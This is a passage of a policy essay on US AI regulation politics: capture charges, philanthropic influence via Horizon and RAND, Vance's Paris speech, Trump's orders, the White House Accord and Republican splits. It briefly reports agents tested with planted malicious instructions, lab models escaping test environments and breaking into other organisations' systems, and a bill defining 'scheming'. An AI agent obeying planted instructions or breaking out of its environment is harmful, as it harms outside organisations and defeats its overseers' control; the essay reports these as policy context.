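There are good reasons to expect some form of regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials know less about AI than the companies they regulate and turn to those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industries threatened by AI, such as law, health care and education, might also capture a central AI regulator to protect themselves. Neither side pays much attention to that possibility, although a teachers' union or a medical association has far more lobbying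 experience than a young AI company.

The record so far supports a narrow version of the economic charge. Licensing can favor the largest companies, and the head of one of them asked for it, though with lighter rules for startups. There is little evidence that large laboratories as a group wanted the binding bills that followed. Internal documents showing that a laboratory backed a rule because it expected the rule to shut out rivals could strengthen the charge. Economists could also compare how many companies start training large models before and after California's and New York's safety laws each take effect.

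### The Horizon fellowship

The network charge is documented in more detail, largely because of Politico. An article it published on October 13, 2023 described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government and at think tanks. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving.

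Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI for the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was then preparing a licensing plan with the Republican Josh Hawley, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

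Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program pursued no particular policy, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk, and did not direct them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

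Some placements also mattered less than a list of names suggests. Young's spokesperson said the fellow in his office had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips.

Outside money for congressional staff was already common. In September 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science ran its own fellowship for six AI specialists in the Senate, some of whom had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Heinrich and Rounds among the senators who took a fellow, so both had fellows from each program. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that technology companies helped pay for the association's fellows. According to Winters (2022) in *Playing Both Sides*, former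 Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had already indirectly paid staff in Biden's White House science office.

The practice has continued on the other side of the argument. In June 2026 an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

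These comparisons make it hard to single out effective altruists, but they do not make Horizon harmless. If Stretton is right, all of these programs are improper, including the ones that technology companies fund. Zwetsloot and many critics of the fellowship agreed on the underlying problem, which is that Congress employs too few people who understand technology.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

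RAND, which has advised the government since the 1940s, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both grants. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had both come from the Biden White House. That April, Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of another philanthropic network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said this was because it was not yet final.

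In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped write Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements for AI developers (summarized in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). According to Politico, RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts, while a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation", and Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, later quoted the passage.

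Some RAND staff were uneasy about effective-altruist influence there. Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of an internal meeting, discussed their complaints with Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He said that even critics considered most effective altruists sincere. He worried that Open Philanthropy funded so many think tanks that researchers who considered extinction risk a distraction were reluctant to say so publicly. This is plausible but hard to check, because it depends on people who would not speak on the record.

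Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, combined the two charges in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made in Senate testimony, and that it protected established AI companies with close ties to RAND. He also accused RAND of helping the administration censor Americans online.

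The letter's claims about RAND's role are better supported than its claims about who benefited. Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND assisted with the order, and the order's match with Alstott's testimony suggests that this help influenced it. But the threshold in the order's reporting rule was high enough to exempt small developers. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

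### From half a billion dollars to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The most widely repeated figures for the network's size come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of AI alarm. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic, she calculated that effective-altruist organizations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on the existential risks of AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and some from the Future Fund of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX. She left out money for work on more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

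By November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The main donors she named were Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. That month Sacks, who in October had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He pointed to a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but 39 percent in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms.

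The poll cannot support that conclusion, because the two countries differ in too many other ways, including how freely their newspapers can criticize a technology the government favors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize. Weiss-Blatt called the movement top-down, but Adelstein noted that her map shows hundreds of separate groups that may share a vocabulary without coordinating.

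A billion dollars is enough to build a field, but it is a poor measure of lobbying because it includes technical research on making AI systems safe. Spread over the years since 2014, it comes to less than $100 million a year.

Larger totals need even more care. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group on the right, reported that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of these figures deceptive. By the project's own count, $611 million, about a tenth of the spending, had gone to political candidates, groups that do not disclose their donors, and AI safety organizations.

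### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

The grants themselves were mostly not secret, though some accounts portrayed them that way. Lazzaro (2023), writing about the Horizon story for Fortune, said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Weiss-Blatt compiled her first total from public data, much of it on the organizations' own websites, and Horizon listed its fellows and where they worked on its site. Open Philanthropy's public page for a later $2.5 million gift to RAND names the official who recommended it.

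The political work was less visible, and Alstott's licensing plan is the clearest example. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and writes online as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". Much ordinary policy work happens this way, but constituents could reasonably want to know who pays the person explaining AI to their senator.

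The financial ties to AI companies are more serious. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as a grant, not an investment. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to put any profit from it into philanthropy. When Politico's article appeared, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board and Matheny was a trustee of the trust that oversees the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also lists Tallinn among Anthropic's early investors.

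Moskovitz's promise addresses the suspicion of personal greed but leaves a conflict of interest, because the foundation would have more to spend if Anthropic did well. The sums involved have since grown much larger. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of the movement, estimated in 2026 that stock in AI companies could provide well over $100 billion for philanthropy. People whose money comes from the success of AI laboratories may soon fund much of the work on regulating them.

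These ties led some critics on the left to suspect instead that talk of extinction helped the industry by drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts tobacco companies, which sowed doubt about the evidence against smoking, with the AI industry, which crowds the debate with possible future risks. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had earlier made a milder version of the argument to Politico, and Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once. Their worry about limited attention is reasonable, but Biden's order did not bear it out, since the draft RAND helped to write also had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy.

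### Whether the money changed policy

The record shows that Open Philanthropy's money put people who took catastrophic risk seriously into positions where they could influence policy, but not that the foundation told them what to recommend. RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from the foundation between 2019 and 2021, both said they controlled their own conclusions.

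Donors may not need to give instructions, however. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Philanthropists can do the same. Each researcher remains honest and independent, but legislators hear one view more often than they otherwise would. This is probably the most accurate version of the network charge, and it applies equally to the technology companies that fund universities and think tanks. Industry also had far more lobbyists. It had hired 85 percent of those working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

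To find out how much difference the money made, researchers would need to obtain RAND's drafts of the executive order and compare them with the final text and with what officials had planned before RAND became involved. For Horizon, they could compare AI bills from offices that had a fellow with bills from similar offices that had asked for one but not received one. Without that second group, they could not tell whether the fellows made senators worry about AI or whether senators asked for fellows because they were already worried.

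## The Trump administration's case for putting competition before safety

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance took up the charge of regulatory capture, telling world leaders in Paris to be suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules. Throughout that year, officials of the second Trump administration argued more broadly that the United States had to lead in AI, that early rules would protect established companies and help China catch up, and that "safety" had become a cover for political bias.

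### The Paris summit

Vance gave his first speech abroad as vice president on February 11 at the AI Action Summit, which Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India co-hosted. The more than 1,000 participants included heads of state, business executives and nonprofit leaders, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

Britain began this series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a declaration that, as MeriTalk noted, had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. The United States signed it. Macron, one of the hosts of the Paris meeting, had already steered it toward innovation and investment, but Vance went much further in that direction. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says near the start that he has come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety.

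American opponents of regulation welcomed Vance's speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it for rejecting Europe's precautionary approach. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, approved of the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

### Vance's argument, claim by claim

Vance attributed America's lead in AI to an "open regulatory environment" that had let companies experiment and invest. He expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that companies would spend on AI in 2028. The country did lead, and no federal law had hindered OpenAI or Google. But it also had the deepest venture capital markets, the largest cloud companies and many of the best universities, and Vance gave no reason to think light regulation mattered more.

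He cited Europe as an example of what early regulation does. He said the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, left small firms facing endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users to avoid both. This is probably the best-supported part of the speech, but it applies poorly to rules for frontier models. The GDPR covers even small businesses, such as a bakery with a mailing list, whereas Biden's reporting rule did not apply to small developers.

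Vance then said that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules are for the people or for the incumbent. This is sensible advice, but his description of the companies was out of date by early 2025, because most of the large laboratories had by then fought binding bills.

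Vance accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of advancing unpopular social agendas through AI. As evidence of political bias, he cited AI image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Google had stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after errors like these. Vance promised that American systems would be free from ideological bias.

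Supporters of safety rules had helped cause this confusion. Companies used "safety" to mean both keeping a model from giving offense and keeping it from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and Biden's order covered both civil rights and biological weapons. But a government can drop one of these aims and keep the other, because a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen does not depend on the tester's politics.

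Without naming China, Vance warned of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI, used it for surveillance and sold cheap cameras and 5G equipment to get inside other countries' networks. He promised to protect American chips and models from theft and to keep adversaries from gaining dangerous capabilities. The fear of losing the lead was fresh because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model close to the best American ones, three weeks earlier.

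How much a safety rule would help China depends on how long it delays American companies and how far ahead they are. If they lead by nine months, a testing rule that delays each release by six weeks would leave them more than seven months ahead, but a licensing agency that takes a year to decide would lose them the lead. Vance didn't make this comparison and treated restriction in general as the danger. He told his audience that the AI future would be won by power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

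He also promised that AI would make workers more productive and never replace them, a point he thought too many AI executives missed. He offered no evidence for this claim, and it has little bearing on rules meant to prevent catastrophe.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but wonderful tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse of AI but leaves out what worries many safety advocates most, an AI system that nobody controls. Vance acknowledged that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" but added that "focus matters."

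### The refusal to sign and the objections

More than 60 nations signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States did not, according to the Associated Press (2025). The mild text called for AI that was accessible, ethical and safe, created no binding rules and contained little about catastrophic risk. China signed it. Britain, like the United States, refused, though a British government spokesperson complained that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

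Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. He agreed with Vance that democracies had to keep the lead. But he expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought governments were too slow to address its risks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI had to be safe and needed the public's confidence, although she promised to cut red tape.

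Amodei's objection is the harder one for Vance to answer, because Amodei accepts his main premise. A country can lead in AI and still lose control of it, and being ahead gives its government some room to insist on precautions. The closest Vance came to a reply was his remark about focus.

Other officials later added that governments should regulate particular uses of AI and that no international body should govern it. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in favor of each nation's "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that he preferred to regulate sector by sector.

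This time the United States endorsed the closing declaration, as did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries endorsed it and that it contained no concrete commitments. Neither declaration was binding, so they differed mostly in emphasis. The New Delhi text stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, which the administration already favored.

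### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, three weeks before the Paris speech. On January 23, 2025, he signed a new order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

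The repeal removed the basis for the reporting rule. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but never finalized it. The White House called Biden's requirements unnecessarily burdensome, which is hard to believe of a rule that affected only a handful of companies. The government gave up its main legal means of finding out what a laboratory's tests had shown.

Trump's instruction to agencies left room for work that did not conflict with his policy, and a good deal of the technical work continued.

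### The renamed AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the federal standards agency, to study and test advanced models. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that for too long, people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

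Lutnick nevertheless kept much of the institute's work. He told the center to make voluntary agreements with companies and to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. He also gave it some tasks more concerned with competition, such as looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

In September 2025, the new center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The testers built agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would find them. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. The evaluation was safety research in the ordinary sense, and it also gave customers a reason to choose American models.

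The new name did reflect a narrower interest. Lutnick directed the center toward "demonstrable" risks. Hacking fits that description better than loss of control, because testers can measure hacking today, while loss of control may be hard to demonstrate before it happens.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan recommended more than 90 actions to speed up innovation, build data centers and power supplies, and spread American AI abroad. It also included more safety work than the Paris speech might have led readers to expect.

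The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. Safety advocates had wanted public money for this kind of research for years.

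The plan also recommended more testing. The renamed center would evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and examine Chinese models for backdoors and other dangerous behavior. Agencies would receive guidelines for their own evaluations, and the government would add AI failures to its plans for responding to cyberattacks.

The plan went further than Biden had on biosecurity. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a dangerous virus. Under Biden, scientists with federal funding were to buy from suppliers who attested that they screened orders and customers. The plan called for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' word. It also called for a way to let suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

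But the plan did not require any AI company to test a model or to tell the government the results. Its requirements applied to agencies, recipients of federal grants and DNA suppliers. The plan also treated some rules as obstacles, and it called for agencies to consider a state's AI laws before awarding AI funding. Trump took this approach further in his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

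The administration also made rules to address its concern about bias. The plan told the standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programs from its guide to managing AI risks. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Officials who had accused others of using government to shape models' output were now using government contracts to do so. A government can reasonably decide what it buys, but this order would probably affect other users too, because a company is unlikely to build a completely different model for Washington.

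The administration also did not always put the lead over China first. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the sales also supply the computing power that Chinese laboratories most lack, and a rule requiring American laboratories to report their test results seems unlikely to have helped China more.

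### The White House accord

The administration became more involved with frontier models in 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order under which officials developed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems. They did not publish the framework, and in September a coalition of policy groups protested this secrecy in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

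*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint points to a weakness in the 2025 position. Without settled rules, a government alarmed by a model may still intervene, in ways that companies will find harder to predict.

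Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases breaking into other organizations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good. With the midterm elections six weeks away, Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

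Only days later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

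- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

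The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Officials had spent much of the previous year attacking Amodei's company. He signed the accord but called it only "a start."

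Trump gave the follow-up to a task force that had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include Scott Kupor, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, so the investors' allies still have a large say.

On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would implement the technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

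### Whether the accord reverses the 2025 position

The administration's attitude has changed. In Paris the vice president mocked worry about safety, and nineteen months later the president signed a document about alignment, biological weapons and models that hack. The accord calls for outside audits, one of the three things Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. Biden's order never required developers to undergo them, so on paper the accord goes further than Biden did on audits.

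The accord requires much less in another respect. Companies had to give Biden's government their test results by law, whereas under the accord an auditor reports to the company's own board, and neither the government nor the public gains a legal right to see the findings. The accord also binds only its signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. A public promise has some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, but that is an indirect way to enforce a safety standard.

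Many people who liked the 2025 policy saw no reversal. Venture capitalists and founders at a technology conference in San Francisco were still celebrating the White House's hands-off approach in October, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). They had good reason to celebrate, because Trump had told the companies to police themselves. The accord also builds on work the administration never abandoned, since the Action Plan had already recommended voluntary testing for most of the same dangers.

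The accord is hard to reconcile with Vance's warning about incumbents, and it is closer to the capture he described than Biden's reporting rule was. Six of the world's richest companies will meet to write safety standards with the government's approval, and no startup is among them. If Congress later turns those standards into law, smaller companies may have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote.

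The administration has thus come to see safety as worth a president's attention, but has barely changed its view on whether the law should require it. The December deadlines make the promises easier to check, but do not determine how useful the audits will be. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor never completed a review.

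## Why populists and many state officials refused to join

Republicans controlled the White House and Congress but were divided over the administration's AI policy. Populist conservatives, who distrust large technology companies and oppose shielding them from state law, publicly attacked it, as did most Republican governors. The split became obvious in June 2025, after the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

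Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for that bill. She admitted on X that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. StateScoop reported that neither she nor her staff had read the whole bill. She called the provision "a violation of state rights", and this became the most common Republican objection.

### Governors and attorneys general

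On June 27, 17 of the 27 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the effort, and Spencer Cox of Utah signed. In their letter, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of American AI dominance. They objected to giving up existing state laws in exchange for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. Those laws included Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI.

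Republican state legislators made the same case. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had worked at Google for five years, said that a decade is "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That November Trump asked Congress to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill, as The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) reported. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories, many of them Republicans, wrote to oppose it. They objected on consumer protection grounds, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. States had passed laws against deepfakes, spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents, and the attorneys general thought Congress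 would respond to new dangers too slowly. Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had not signed the governors' letter, now called removing the states' jurisdiction "a subsidy to Big Tech".

These officials were also defending their own power, since an attorney general has less to enforce if federal law overrides state law. This helps explain why people who agree on little else signed the same letters, though it does not make them wrong. The states' rights argument also leaves open what the rules should be. In March 2026, a group of state lawmakers called federalism a principle that conservatives "have long defended" (State lawmakers, 2026), but a legislator can believe that and still vote against every AI safety bill in their own state.

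### Children, work and religion

Other conservatives had more specific complaints. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who co-sponsored the Senate amendment against the moratorium, warned that the measure could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee's creators include Nashville's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, campaigned against preemption and commissioned polls in which more voters opposed it than supported it. These polls are weak evidence of public opinion because a campaigner paid for them, but they made it somewhat easier for Republican legislators to defy the president.

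Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, combined most of these complaints. His GUARD Act would make companies criminally liable if their products made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he wrote that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026, and he blamed technology companies for pressure against a floor vote.

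At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on September 4, 2025, Hawley predicted that machines would push aside truckers, cashiers and young professionals while "tech barons" grew richer, and that America would end up with a caste system (UnHerd, 2025). Vance had promised in Paris that AI would never replace workers. Hawley's prediction is no better supported than Vance's, but it leads to a very different policy. Hawley also doubted that money could make up for lost work, and later wrote that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem.

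Hawley's main target in the speech was transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025), from his office, quotes him as saying that this ideal "rejects the common man's worth". This is a serious charge to religious conservatives, who believe that human worth comes from God and does not depend on intelligence. Some people did hold views like those Hawley attacked. The founders of e/acc had professed no special loyalty to biological life, though few people in the AI industry go that far.

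Arguments about technology at earlier meetings of the conference had mainly concerned censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Many conservatives still resented the companies that had suspended Trump's accounts in 2021. On the evening of Hawley's speech, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Trump at a White House dinner. *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion article in the Christian magazine WORLD, used the speech and the dinner to illustrate the right's division over AI.

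### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Later that month Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required much more of AI companies than Biden's order did. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any system whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the order used. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights.

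A developer that refused could not release its model, even as open source, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The largest laboratories could afford that minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, but the bill sets no maximum.

The department would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge of the system). It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition or "healthy labor markets". No laboratory test can show what a model will do to the labor market, and that phrase probably reflects Hawley's politics more than any method of evaluation.

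Some of the other definitions are too broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system acts against its instructions, so a chatbot that replied in English when asked for French would qualify. The breadth matters less than it would in a criminal law, because a test would mainly lead to a report to the developer.

Developers would have to take the tests but would not have to pass them, so the program falls short of the license Altman had asked for in 2023. It could still work like one in practice, because the bill doesn't specify when a developer has finished taking part, and a slow or hostile department might delay a release by leaving its tests incomplete. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence,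 "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill shows that a populist Republican could support the central demands of safety advocates, but not that many would. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed Blumenthal, a Democrat, as the only cosponsor. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described him as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

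### Fear of catastrophe and fear of companies

Some of these critics' objections would still apply if everyone knew that AI would stay under human control. The governors' objections would, because their letter concerned fake images and disclosure and did not mention extinction. So would much of Hawley's speech, since AI under human control could still replace truckers. His bill with Blumenthal, however, is largely about systems that escape control.

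Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, fears both AI itself and the power of oligarchs. He called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", as Responsible Statecraft reported, and he also said that American citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". In September 2026 Joe Allen, a writer associated with Bannon's show, told a conservative audience in Dallas that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already "broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). Allen was describing a loss of control in the language of border politics. There had been real incidents, such as the one that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

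Those incidents led 26 attorneys general to ask Congress for frontier safety rules that September. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists requests for federal oversight of testing, public findings after accidents, and international cooperation to prevent harmful superintelligence. The signatories also wanted Congress to leave state laws alone.

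Republican attorneys general were much more willing to defend state laws than to ask for federal ones on frontier models. Of the 36 jurisdictions that opposed preemption in November 2025, 23 signed the new letter. Eleven of the 36 were states with Republican attorneys general at the time, and none of them signed again. Oklahoma was the only state with a Republican attorney general to sign the new letter. That letter came six weeks before the midterm elections and asked for much more than the first, so some Republicans may have objected to its timing or to a single demand.

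### Where Democrats, unions and child-safety groups agreed

Democrats opposed the moratorium almost unanimously, and some of them agreed with Hawley on data centers. In February 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring data centers to supply their own power so that households would not pay for it. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data center construction until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

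Sanders and Bannon agreed much less about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home. The two plans are hard to combine because a pause that each country can verify requires considerable contact between their laboratories. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Winsor (2026) found in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that party leaders were reluctant to take on the technology companies except, in part, over data centers.

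Organized labor had no single position either. Construction unions resisted a ban on data centers because they wanted the jobs, while the American Federation of Teachers helped pay for a super PAC that opposed the AI industry's candidates. Actors and screenwriters mainly fought over consent and payment for the use of their work in AI training. According to Gage's *The AI Factions*, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had not brought these groups together.

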